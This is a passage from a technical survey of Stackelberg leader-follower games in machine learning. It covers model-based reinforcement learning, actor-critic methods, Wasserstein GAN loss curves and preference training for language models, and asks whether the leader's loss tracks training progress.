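The single-level form does not create a minimiser where the original problem has none. In one of their examples, L_A = a + b and L_B = ab, with b between 0 and 1. If a must lie between −0.5 and 1, the pessimistic loss is a + 1 when a ≤ 0 and a when a > 0. Its infimum is 0, which the leader can approach but not reach. Matching this loss at a positive a in the single-level form requires a weight w of at least 1/a, so w grows without limit as a approaches 0. A solver may also stop at a = −0.5, a local solution with a loss of 0.5.

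## The test case in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, or state. Model-free methods improve the policy using only real experience, which can be slow and, on a robot, expensive. Model-based methods also train a world model, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to simulate more experience for improving the policy. The model is accurate only in situations like those in its training data, but the policy reaches new ones as it changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat this mutual dependence as a game.

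### A policy player and a model player

Write M for the real environment, M̂ for the learned model and π for the policy. The return J(π, M) is the expected total reward when π acts in the real environment, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. J(π, M̂) is the return that the model predicts. The players' problems are

policy player: maximise J(π, M̂) over π

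model player: minimise ℓ(M̂, μ) over M̂,

where μ is the distribution of states and actions that π produces in the real environment. The loss ℓ averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next state are from the true ones. For normally distributed predictions with a fixed variance, it reduces to squared prediction error. The game is general-sum, and neither player's objective contains the real return J(π, M).

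As a small example of how the players interact, suppose the policy picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the environment returns a reward of a(1 − a). The model predicts a reward of ma, where m is its only parameter. If the policy always plays a, the model fits the data best with m = 1 − a. The best real return is 1/4, at a = 1/2.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns a policy and a model that are each close to a best response to the other. It makes two assumptions. At every time step, the model's prediction error on the policy's own data is at most ε_M. No other policy has a predicted return, in the same model, more than ε_π above that of π. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and π* is the best policy for the real environment, then

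J(π*, M) − J(π, M) ≤ ε_π + 2γR_max√ε_M/(1 − γ)² + 2R_max D/(1 − γ).

The proof splits the gap into three parts, one for each term:

- The first term, ε_π, covers imperfect planning, because π may not be the best policy in the model. More computation can reduce it.
- The second covers the difference between the predicted and real returns of π. Small errors accumulate, so after t steps the predicted and real state distributions can differ by t times the one-step error, which is where the square of 1 − γ comes from. More data can reduce this term if the model is flexible enough.
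- The third covers the model's error about π*, a policy that it may never have seen in action. D is the total variation distance between the states and actions that π* visits in the model and in reality. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The third term can be large even when the first two are zero. In the example, suppose a = 1 and m = 0. The model predicts a reward of 0 for every action, so no change to the policy would raise its predicted return. The prediction is also correct for a = 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, but its real return is 0 instead of 1/4. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the third term to the difficulty of exploration and note that model-free methods face a similar problem. They suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states, so that the model is trained on more than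 the states the current policy usually visits.

The bound is too loose to predict performance. With γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments, and R_max = 1, the return of any policy is at most 200. The bound's second term alone exceeds 200 unless ε_M is below about 0.000006, and the third term alone exceeds 200 whenever D is above 0.5.

### Policy as leader

If the policy leads, each candidate policy gets a model fitted to its own data, and the leader maximises J(π, M̂^π), where M̂^π is that model. Their algorithm, PAL (policy as leader), repeats three steps:

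1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record the results.
2. Train the model on recent data until it is close to its best response.
3. Improve the policy inside the new model with a few small steps.

Step 3 uses the truncated gradient, which ignores how changing the policy affects the next model. In the example, the leader's loss is −ma, so the truncated gradient is −m, or −(1 − a) after the model has adapted. The leader therefore keeps raising a until it reaches 1, where the return is zero. Adding the indirect term, a, gives −(1 − 2a), which is zero at the true optimum, a = 1/2.

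The harm comes from the model's limited capacity. If the policy randomised and the model were exact for every action the policy might take, a small change in the action probabilities would not change the model, so the indirect term would be zero. A large neural network with plenty of data may come close to this case, but a network trained on a few thousand samples may not.

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that an approximate solution of the policy-led problem inherits the guarantee of Theorem 1. This does not follow directly, because the theorem compares policies within one fixed model, while in the policy-led problem each policy has its own model. At the solution a = 1/2, the model has m = 1/2, and in that fixed model a = 1 would appear to earn twice as much. A different argument gives a stronger guarantee. If the model can fit every policy's data with an error of at most ε_M, each policy's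 predicted return is within the theorem's second term of its real return. A leader within ε of the best predicted return is then within ε plus twice that term of the best real return, without the theorem's third term. This guarantee does not extend to PAL, which can stop at equilibria like a = 1 because it uses the truncated gradient.

### Model as leader

If the model leads, the policy is the follower and maximises its return in whatever model it receives. The leader minimises its prediction error on the data that this policy generates. The algorithm, MAL (model as leader), also repeats three steps:

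1. Optimise the policy in the current model with many steps.
2. Run it in the real environment and add the results to all earlier data.
3. Train the model briefly on the combined data.

The old data keep the model from changing quickly. With them, the model minimises its error on a mixture of past policies' data, whereas the leader's loss counts only the current policy's data. The truncated gradient leaves out how a change in the model would change the policy and therefore the data.

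The table gives the main settings. Both algorithms update the policy with natural policy gradient, which limits how much each step can change the action probabilities.

| Setting | Policy as leader | Model as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples before the first round | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Real samples per round | 5 episodes' worth, at most 1,000 | 20 episodes' worth, at most 3,000 |
| Data kept | Latest 2,500 samples | All |
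| Passes over the data per round | 100 | 10 |
| Policy steps per round | 4 | 25 |

In the first baseline, gradient descent-ascent, each player takes one gradient step per round, computed against the other's old parameters. PAL would differ from gradient descent-ascent even with a single model step, because PAL's policy responds to the updated model. In the second baseline, each player adopts its full best response to the other's previous choice. The policy may then change so much that the model's data no longer cover the policy's behaviour.

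### The robot experiments

The main comparison used four simulated robot tasks. A three-fingered claw turned a faucet, a four-legged robot turned to face a given direction, an arm with seven joints reached for points in space, and a hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotated a pen. The goal changed at random in every episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted the average success rate against the number of real samples.

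PAL and MAL learned all four tasks with nearly steady improvement, and PAL learned faster. Gradient descent-ascent eventually reached a success rate of almost 100%, but it needed many more samples and its performance fluctuated during training. Simultaneous best responses made no consistent progress. Soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, was about as sample-efficient as gradient descent-ascent in published results on the claw and four-legged tasks.

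These results support letting one player learn quickly while the other learns slowly. In each baseline, both players learn at the same speed, slowly in one and quickly in the other. The experiments do not test whether anticipating the follower helps, because every algorithm leaves out the indirect term. The paper leaves the full gradient and unrolling to future work. Its appendix describes a search over settings for PAL and MAL but gives no settings for the baselines, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

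A second comparison used three standard OpenAI Gym tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, hopping on one leg and walking on four legs. The curves for the competing methods came from a 2019 paper. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that PAL was about twice as sample-efficient as MBPO, the best earlier model-based method, and nearly ten times as sample-efficient as the other methods. In the appendix, they limit the claim about MBPO to the pendulum and the hopper. For the hopping and walking tasks, they added the velocity of the robot's centre of mass to the observations so that they could compute rewards in simulation, as some earlier work had done. PAL and MAL also trained on simulated runs of hundreds of steps, although long simulated runs had been unstable in the MBPO paper.

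### Changing dynamics and changing goals

Two further tests with the seven-joint arm compared the leaders when conditions changed during training, measuring the average distance between the fingertip and the goal. PAL recovered faster when the length of the forearm changed after 10,000 samples, and MAL recovered faster when the goals moved to a different region of space after 8,000 samples.

PAL soon discards data from the old arm, while MAL continues to train on them. When only the goals change, the old data remain valid, and MAL benefits from its broader model and larger policy updates. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore recommend PAL for drifting dynamics, and MAL for changing goals or multi-task learning. But PAL kept 2,500 samples while MAL kept everything, so PAL's advantage under drifting dynamics may be due more to the amount of old data than to which player leads. Running both algorithms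 with the same data buffer would separate the two explanations.

### Did the leader's loss track progress?

None of the paper's figures shows the leader's loss during training. The main ones plot success rate, return or distance to the goal, all measured in the real task. An appendix plot for the faucet task comes closest. It compares predicted and real faucet angles over an episode, after 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 samples. The errors shrink with training, and the long-run error falls to about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. PAL has the lower error early on and MAL at the end. The plotted error is related to MAL's leader loss, but it covers one variable over many steps, while the loss measures one-step error.

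The near-steady rise in success rates is consistent with a falling leader's loss, but it does not show that the loss alone would have been enough to track progress. When the policy is the leader, the loss is the negative of the predicted return, which can mislead between model updates. In the example, suppose a = 0.2 and the model has adapted to m = 0.8. If the policy moves to a = 0.6 before the model adapts again, the predicted return is 0.48, but the real return is 0.24. The two agree once the model has adapted, so the best time to record the predicted return is after fitting the model and before changing the policy. The real return is a better guide, and it requires no extra data because PAL runs its policy in the real environment in every round.

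When the model is the leader, its loss can be as low as possible while the policy is poor. In the example, for any negative m, the model predicts that every positive a gives a negative reward, so the policy picks a = 0. The prediction for a = 0 is correct, so the leader's loss is zero, but the real return is also zero. Here, a low loss and a policy that is optimal in the model together make the first two terms of Theorem 1 small, but they do not reduce the third.

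### Several models that fit equally well

The game often has tied best responses. Several models may predict the policy's data equally well but differ in all their other predictions, and several policies may have the same return in one model. Rajeswaran and colleagues handle these ties with the pessimistic rule, under which the leader optimises against the tied response that is worst for it.

They use this rule to explain some common techniques. When the policy leads, an ensemble of separately trained models is a small sample from the best-response set, and a cautious leader improves its policy against the worst member. When the model leads, the policy can be given bonuses for random behaviour or for visiting states where the models disagree. These bonuses push the policy towards situations that the model predicts badly, so among policies with similar returns, they favour those that are worse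 for the leader.

Their own algorithm improves the policy's average return over its ensemble instead of applying the pessimistic rule. It trains four models, simulates trajectories in each and pools them to compute one policy gradient. This protects the policy against errors specific to any single model, but a policy can still do well on average and badly in one of the four. Even a worst-case rule would not reveal a mistake that all four models share.

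### Keeping the indirect term in actor-critic learning

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) restored the indirect term in a different reinforcement-learning game. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the future reward of the actor's actions. The actor maximises the critic's estimate, and the critic minimises its estimation error. When the actor leads, it follows the full gradient, with the critic's Hessian regularised as in Fiez and colleagues' GAN experiments.

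The paper illustrates the method with one decision θ, whose true reward is −θ²/5, and a critic that estimates this reward as wθ. The critic's best response is w = −θ/5, so the actor's reduced objective is exactly the true reward. The truncated gradient is w, or −θ/5 at the best response, which is half the true slope of −2θ/5. Both methods therefore push θ towards zero. The actor and critic circle many times before settling with the truncated gradient, but reach the solution almost directly with the full gradient. The curvature of the critic's loss is 2θ², which is zero at the solution. The paper's local convergence theorem requires positive curvature there, so it does not cover this example.

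The larger experiments measured average return per episode on Gym tasks. With the actor as leader, the Stackelberg versions of three standard algorithms matched or beat the originals in every test. In balancing a pole on a cart, the Stackelberg version with one critic step per actor step did better than the ordinary method with 80 critic steps per actor step. The gain over soft actor-critic was small, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that that algorithm's bonus for random actions already makes the game easier to solve. The actor was always the better leader. Their explanation is that the critic, because of its squared-error loss, can find a best response more easily than the actor can.

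### Learning representations at a different speed

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a single network into two players. The follower is the encoder, which turns raw observations into features, and the leader is the Q-function, which uses those features to estimate the total future reward of each action. Both losses use the Bellman error, the difference between the Q-function's estimate and a target made from the observed reward plus an estimate for the next state. The leader minimises the mean squared error, and the follower minimises the variance of the errors.

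SCORER drops the indirect term and gives the encoder a higher learning rate. Dropping the term may do little harm here. The mean squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of its mean, so once the encoder, as follower, has minimised the variance, it can affect the leader's loss only through the squared mean. If the Q-function's output has an adjustable constant for each action, as is usual, the mean error is zero when the leader stops moving. The indirect term is then also zero, so restoring it would not move the leader from this point.

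The convergence analysis requires the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's to approach zero. In the experiments, both rates fell to zero on the same schedule, so the ratio stayed fixed. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the follower's rate was five times the leader's for standard Q-learning agents and twice the leader's for PQN, a newer and stronger algorithm.

SCORER raised the score of a standard Q-learning agent in MinAtar's version of Breakout from about 19 to about 65, over 30 seeds, but barely changed its score in Asterix. Combined with PQN, it improved on PQN's results in two of five full Atari games and matched them in the other three. Making the encoder the leader reduced performance below that of the original single network.

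Nearly all these results are returns or success rates. The exception is a loss curve for Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 that makes a standard learning method diverge. That method's loss grew without limit while SCORER's converged, so here the loss separated success from failure. In ordinary training the leader's loss is harder to interpret, because an older copy of the networks supplies the targets, and each update to that copy changes the function the leader is minimising.

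The paper on the drone system *CoNav-UAV* describes the game between policy and model as the closest formulation to its own. The system's alternating updates also leave out the indirect term, and the leader improves by storing written advice from past missions. The paper reports the share of successful searches, which was up to 30.8 percentage points higher than with earlier methods in the city scene used for training.

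### Adversarial models without new data

The predicted return matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the program has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot test its policy. A policy can then exploit the model's errors by leading to situations where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. One remedy is to make the model an opponent that minimises the policy's return while staying close to the data.

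*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the policy the leader of such a game and keeps the indirect term. The follower picks the model that is worst for the policy within a set distance of the one that fits the data best. If the real environment is also within that distance, the leader's predicted return against a best-responding follower is a lower bound on its real return. This gives the leader's loss a clear meaning that it lacks in the original game. But if the follower has not yet reached its best response, the predicted return can be too high.

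The method, ROMBRL, averaged 77.7 over three seeds on twelve simulated locomotion tasks with noise added to the movements, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The next best method scored 70.7, and RAMBO, a 2022 method that alternates between updating an adversarial model and a policy, scored 55.8. On nine of the tasks run without noise, ROMBRL scored 92.8 and the best competitor 95.9.

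On one task, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of updating the policy. Alternating updates gave the lowest return. Adding the indirect term for a follower with a fixed penalty on its distance from the data raised the return only slightly, while using the indirect term for a follower with a strict distance limit raised it much more. They attribute this larger gain to the policy update accounting for how the limit affects the model. However, by their formula, the indirect term for the strict limit is zero when the follower is at its exact best response. The envelope argument applies because the follower minimises the same return that the leader maximises, and the policy does not change which models are allowed. The benefit must therefore come from how the players learn before the follower reaches its best response, or from approximations in the calculation.

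An adversarial follower can also make the predicted return far too low. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied the weight that RAMBO gives to its adversarial term, which was originally 0.0003. On the task they plot in detail, raising the weight to 0.005 barely changed the estimated values. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradient exploded and training collapsed.

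Their alternative, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest found within a chosen distance of the recorded one. A larger distance makes the model more cautious. ROMI does not differentiate through the interaction between policy and model, but it does use the indirect term in a second game. In that game, a weighting network leads by deciding how much each training example counts, and the model follows by fitting the weighted data. The weights affect the leader's loss only through the fitted model, so the direct term is zero and a truncated gradient would be zero too. ROMI clearly outperformed RAMBO on the benchmark scores that Qiao and colleagues measured.

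## Evidence from generative adversarial networks and preference training

The reinforcement-learning papers mostly reported returns and success rates, so they do not show whether the leader's loss would have reflected the same progress. Research on GANs gives a more direct test, because researchers have plotted the loss next to the images the generator was producing at the time. Two recent papers on language models allow a similar check.

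### The generator as leader

The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and the discriminator's output D estimates the probability that a sample is real. In the original zero-sum version, the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises

V = (average of log D over real samples) + (average of log(1 − D) over generated samples).

With the generator as leader, the reduced loss F is the highest V that any discriminator can reach against it. If the discriminator can be any function, F equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and generated data, minus 2 log 2. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. F therefore ranges from about −1.386 for a perfect generator to 0 for one whose samples the discriminator can always recognise.

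*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example where this F is useless as a measure of progress. The real data are points spread along a vertical line at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces the same line at position θ. A perfect discriminator can separate the two lines whenever θ is not 0, so F is 0 at θ = 1 and still 0 at θ = 0.001. It drops to −1.386 only when the lines coincide. Even if the follower best responds at every step, the leader's loss stays constant, with zero gradient, until the generator exactly matches the data.

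They proposed the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance that the generated points must move to match the real ones, which in the example is |θ|. The follower, now called a critic, scores each sample. It maximises the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated samples, subject to the score changing by at most 1 per unit of distance. The maximum equals the Wasserstein distance. In the example, the critic can use the score wx, where x is the horizontal position and w lies between −1 and 1. The leader's loss is then −wθ, and its maximum over w is |θ|. This is the earlier bilinear game with the sign reversed and the follower's choice of w limited to that range.

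### The first readable loss curves

Arjovsky and colleagues tested an algorithm in which the critic takes five steps for each generator step. After every critic step, the algorithm clips each of the critic's weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. This keeps the slope of the critic's score below some constant K, so the maximum of the critic's objective is at most K times the Wasserstein distance. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce this limit on the slope, but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

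They trained generators on photographs of bedrooms, at 64 by 64 pixels, in three set-ups:

- With a convolutional generator and critic, the loss fell quickly and the images improved.
- With a simpler, fully connected generator and the same critic, the loss fell steadily and the images improved.
- With fully connected networks on both sides and high learning rates, training failed. The loss stayed flat and the images did not change.

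The third run is useful evidence because the curve also showed a failure. In other runs, training sometimes became unstable when the critic used momentum or a high learning rate, and the loss blew up as the images got worse.

For comparison, "Wasserstein GAN" also plots the estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that the discriminator's loss provides in standard GAN training. With a convolutional generator, the images improved while the estimate stayed constant or rose, often staying close to its maximum of 0.69. With fully connected networks on both sides, the estimate went up and down regardless of image quality. The generator's loss did not track image quality either. Standard training gives the generator a separate loss because the minimax objective V provides almost no gradient once the discriminator is good.

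A slow follower cannot fully explain the standard curves. Apart from sampling error, the discriminator's estimate can never exceed the true divergence, so an estimate near 0.69 means the true value is also near 0.69. The observed loss was then close to F, but F was almost constant. When the estimate rises from a lower value, the discriminator may simply be catching up.

Arjovsky and colleagues smoothed the Wasserstein curves and judged the images by eye, without calculating a correlation. They did not propose the loss as a way to compare models. The constant K depends on the critic's architecture, so the losses of two models with different critics are on different scales. A critic with limited capacity may also underestimate the true distance by an unknown amount.

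### A critic that overfits

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that clipping pushed critics towards very simple functions and could make gradients explode or vanish, so they replaced it with a penalty. Their version, WGAN-GP, adds to the critic's loss ten times the squared difference between the slope of its score and 1, measured at random points between real and generated samples. On the bedroom photographs, the loss again fell towards a minimum during training.

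They then trained large networks on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and measured the critic's estimate of the distance on both these images and a validation set. With either method, the two curves moved apart. With the gradient penalty, the estimate gradually rose on the training images while it fell on the validation images, so someone watching only the training curve would have thought that the generator was getting worse.

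This happened because the critic overfitted faster than the generator. A critic that has memorised the training images can give them high scores for reasons that do not apply to new images, which exaggerates the distance. Gulrajani and colleagues warned that once this happens, the loss may no longer track sample quality. The falling validation curve does not prove improvement either, because the same overfitted critic produced it. More training brings a critic closer to its best response on the training images, but the generator's true F depends on the distribution the images came from.

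### A separate worst-case discriminator

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, address both the lagging follower and the overfitting. At a checkpoint, they freeze the generator and train a separate discriminator against it for a fixed number of steps. The value of V against this discriminator is their "minimax loss", an estimate of F. They also train a separate generator against the GAN's frozen discriminator to compute the duality gap. They split the data into three parts, one for training the GAN, one for training the worst-case opponents and one for measuring the result.

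The worst-case discriminator starts from the current discriminator's weights, which saves time and means that it normally ends up at least as strong as the current one. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, computing the minimax loss took about 7 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the duality gap and 120 seconds for the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID is a common measure of image quality that compares real and generated images using the features of a pretrained classifier, and lower values are better.

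The first tests used points in a plane, grouped into 8, 20 or 25 clusters, so the number of clusters a generator covered was an independent measure of quality. Over ten stable runs, this number had a correlation of between −0.93 and −0.97 with the minimax loss, but only between −0.59 and −0.71 with the duality gap. The minimax loss also correlated more strongly with how many points fell close to a cluster, except in the 20-cluster case, where the correlation was −0.58 for the minimax loss and −0.64 for the duality gap.

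Grnarova and colleagues then compared four types of GAN on CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlation of each measure with FID. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty both limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change.

| Type of GAN | Minimax loss and FID | Duality gap and FID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without regularisation | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Standard, with spectral normalisation | 0.85 | 0.93 |
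| Standard, with both | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wasserstein, with gradient penalty | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The 0.32 is the clearest failure, and Grnarova and colleagues suggest that without regularisation the generator may have been improving while the discriminator got worse. The duality gap counts the errors of both players, whereas F and FID depend only on the generator. The leader's loss is therefore more relevant to someone who wants a good generator and plans to discard the discriminator.

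The method also worked on data where FID is less suitable. For simulated maps of matter in the universe, the minimax loss correlated at 0.51 to 0.75 with three statistics that cosmologists use, compared with 0.21 to 0.40 for FID. For generated text, both new measures could identify a good point to stop training.

Some failures showed up only in the size of the duality gap, not in its trend. When a generator of handwritten digits came to produce only one digit, the gap was flat, as it would be after successful training, but well above zero. In another GAN, the gap was small for 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed.

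These estimates depend on how well the new opponents learn. For one poor model, the estimated gap grew from 10.0 after 500 optimisation steps to 12.3 after 2,000, although the ranking of the five models tested did not change. The estimates also have the weakness that Sidheekh and colleagues identified at points where both gradients are zero.

One of Grnarova and colleagues' own results also suggests an estimation problem. They compared real images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes with sets containing only two, four or six of the classes, and obtained minimax losses of −1.69, −2.53 and −3.14. But a discriminator that always outputs one half scores −1.386, so the true maximum cannot be lower than that. The trained discriminators were probably overconfident and did worse than guessing on the test images. The three sets are in the right order, but replacing each score with −1.386 would make them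 all equal, so the order must reflect how badly the discriminators failed and not the value of F. Comparing each estimate with −1.386 would reveal this error and take almost no computation.

### What the Wasserstein loss was tracking

In 2021 Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues challenged the theory behind the Wasserstein curves in a paper whose title gives their conclusion, *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They write the generator's problem as minimising the same F, and call the premise that the discriminator always plays its best response the "optimal discriminator assumption".

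To test the premise, they calculated the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 41.21. They then trained a WGAN-GP critic on these sets for 300,000 steps, whereas in ordinary training a critic gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes. Even after they corrected for the slope of the critic's score, its estimate was about ten times too small, and other settings did not fix this. In a full training run on points in a plane, the true distance at the end was 6.9 times the corrected loss.

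A loss curve can still show progress despite an error of this size. In the example with two lines, suppose the critic's slope w can be at most 0.1. The loss is then 0.1|θ|, which is ten times too small but still falls whenever the generator improves. The curve becomes misleading when this factor changes during training. If the critic's slope grows from 0.1 to 0.2 while θ falls from 1 to 0.5, the loss stays at 0.1 although the generator has halved its distance from the data.

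Something similar may have happened when Stanczuk and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on photographs of faces. The faces became more realistic, but the loss did not fall. The researchers explain that this loss reflects how well the generator is doing compared with the current discriminator. In Stackelberg terms, it was the leader's observed loss against a follower that was still learning.

Using a more accurate distance did not help either. They also trained a GAN with a method that closely approximates the Wasserstein distance between batches of real and generated images, and its faces were blurry. One reason is that the batches are too small. The distance between two batches from the same distribution should be zero, but they estimate that getting it down to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take more than 10²⁰ samples. On average, a batch of real faces was further from another batch of real faces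 than from a batch of identical copies of the average face. Generating the average face would therefore give a lower loss than generating realistic faces. They also blame the distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel, so two very different pictures can be closer than two versions of the same picture.

They attribute the success of Wasserstein GANs to other causes. Limiting the slope of the discriminator helps training whatever the loss is, and in their experiment it also improved a standard GAN. Well-chosen settings may explain much of the rest, since Lucic and colleagues found in 2017 that standard GANs could do about as well when properly tuned.

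This undermines the explanation for the readable curves more than the observation itself. A clipped critic has its own best response and therefore its own F, which measures how well critics of that kind can separate real images from generated ones. This F can track image quality without being close to the Wasserstein distance, and convolutional critics may measure image quality better than a pixel-by-pixel distance does. The bedroom curves are consistent with a critic that stayed near its best response. The face experiment shows that a critic may not stay there, so a Wasserstein loss curve needs the same checks as any other leader's loss.

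### A language model that answers first

The game in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has a leader that answers a prompt and a follower that sees both the prompt and the answer, and then tries to write a better one. A preference model estimates the probability P that people would prefer the leader's answer to the follower's. For a given prompt, the losses are

L_A = −P − τ_B KL_B + τ_A KL_A

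L_B = P + τ_B KL_B.

KL_A and KL_B are the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the players' policies from fixed reference models, and τ_A and τ_B are the weights of these penalties. The follower's penalty counts in the leader's favour.

As with the entropy bonus in Kudo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gives the follower a unique best response. If q is a reply's chance of beating the leader's answer, the best response gives that reply a probability proportional to

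(its probability under the reference model) × exp(q/τ_B).

Any other policy has a loss that is higher by exactly τ_B times its divergence from this one, and that divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two replies, one that would beat the leader's answer 80% of the time and one that would beat it 50% of the time. The best response picks the stronger reply about 95% of the time when τ_B = 0.1, but only about 57% of the time when τ_B = 1.

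This best response is defined separately for each of the leader's answers, so it does not depend on how often the leader gives them. The follower's sensitivity to the leader's policy is therefore zero, and the truncated gradient is exact once the follower has converged. This is true only if the follower can learn a separate response to every answer, and a neural network with limited capacity may be unable to.

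The paper's formula for the leader's best policy leaves out the follower's penalty, although the objective and the training algorithm both include it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* covers the same kind of game, and its formula includes the penalty. The omission probably matters little in the experiments, where the chosen penalty weight was 0.001.

The follower's advantage makes the leader's objective hard to interpret in absolute terms. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. For each answer, a majority prefers one of the others. The leader's best choice is A, to which the follower replies with C, and 40% of people prefer the leader's answer. Choosing B or C would reduce this to 30%, so a preference rate of 40% can be the best possible result.

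### Training and results

The algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both players at the same time with truncated gradients and gives the follower a higher learning rate. To save memory, one network plays both roles. It acts as leader when it receives only the prompt, and as follower when it also receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. A weight κ on the follower's loss term replaces the separate learning rate. Setting κ to 5 worked better than 1 or 10.

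The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and ran for 1,000 steps of 32 prompts each. The preference model came from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 human-rated dialogues. The baselines were RLOO, which trains against a single reward score, and Nash-MD-PG, which searches for a Nash equilibrium. After training, the preference model favoured the leader's answers over the starting model's 73.4% of the time, and the follower's 80.0% of the time. The leader was about level with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of comparisons.

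The method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower scored 61.9%.

### Did the leader's objective improve?

The researchers chose their settings by how often the preference model favoured a trained model over the starting one. They did not use the leader's objective for this, and the main results do not show how that objective changed during training. But the published comparisons are enough to estimate its values at the start and the end, leaving out the small penalties. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preference model favoured the first answer over each alternative.

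| Source of the first answer | Against the starting model's answer | Against the starting model's revision | Against the trained follower's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| RLOO | 59.3 | 55.7 | 33.5 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1 | 63.7 | 40.0 |
| StackelbergGDA leader | 73.4 | 63.8 | 39.4 |

Over training, the leader's win rate against the starting model's answers rose from 50% to 73.4%. Its win rate against the follower fell from 45.1% when the follower was untrained to 39.4% when the follower was trained. Someone who recorded only the win rate against the follower would wrongly conclude that the leader had got worse.

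The last column removes this problem by using the same strong follower for every model. The leader's rate doubles, from 19.7% to 39.4%. This is close to measuring F at two checkpoints, and it agrees with the independent comparison on which models are better, with the top two almost level in both. The estimate is imperfect because the follower learned to improve the trained leader's answers, not those of the other models. A follower trained against the starting model might push that model's rate below 19.7%, which would make the leader's improvement larger.

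### Searching for errors in preference models

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) uses the same order of play to find mistakes in the preference models themselves. The paper trains five preference models on separate sets of prompts. The follower tries to write an answer that makes the five models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader tries to write one that makes this difficult. The leader's loss is the variance of the five predictions, and the follower's loss is the negative of that variance. Both players are also penalised for moving away from a reference model.

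For this game, the paper gives an exact formula for the error that a lagging follower causes. For each leader answer,

(loss against the best response) − (loss against the current follower) = τ_B × (the current follower's divergence from its best response).

The earlier bound for a lagging follower gave only an upper limit, but here the observed loss is too low by a known expression that is never negative. When the algorithm stores a separate probability for every possible reply, the bound on this error is multiplied by 1 − βτ_B at each step, where β is the follower's step size. If βτ_B = 0.1 and the variance is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error is below 0.01 after 44 steps. With a language model, nobody can calculate the divergence, because the best response involves a sum over all possible replies.

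The convergence proof requires the product of step size and penalty weight to be larger for the follower than for the leader. Training with language models was often unstable, even with the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start, so the researchers also gradually raised the ratio between the two players' learning rates from 1 to its final value.

Disagreement was a moderately good sign of error. A language model judged which answer was better. The five models' average prediction agreed with this judge 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, but only 59.4% of the time on the tenth with the most.

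After training, the two players produced more of the useful comparisons. A comparison counted as suspicious if its variance would have put it in the top 10% for the untrained pair. By this measure, 33.7% of the trained pair's comparisons were suspicious. Comparisons that were both suspicious and wrong made up 9.6% of the trained pair's output and 4.4% of the untrained pair's. However, the untrained pair made more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4%, so the method is better at finding errors that disagreement can reveal than at producing errors in general.

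The mean variance, which the leader is supposed to minimise, rose from 0.0051 for the untrained pair to 0.0139 for the trained pair. The researchers treat this as a success because they wanted to find comparisons on which the models disagree. As a measure of the leader's progress, the rise would suggest failure, but it has the same flaw as the 45.1% and 39.4% above, because the follower also changed. The leader's answers were good by another standard, since the judge preferred them to those of a model trained for a Nash equilibrium 54.9% of the time, and to those of a StackelbergGDA leader 50.7% of the time.

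Neither comparison shows whether the leader became better at preventing disagreement. Testing this would require the retraining procedure described earlier, with one new follower for the untrained leader and another for the trained one.
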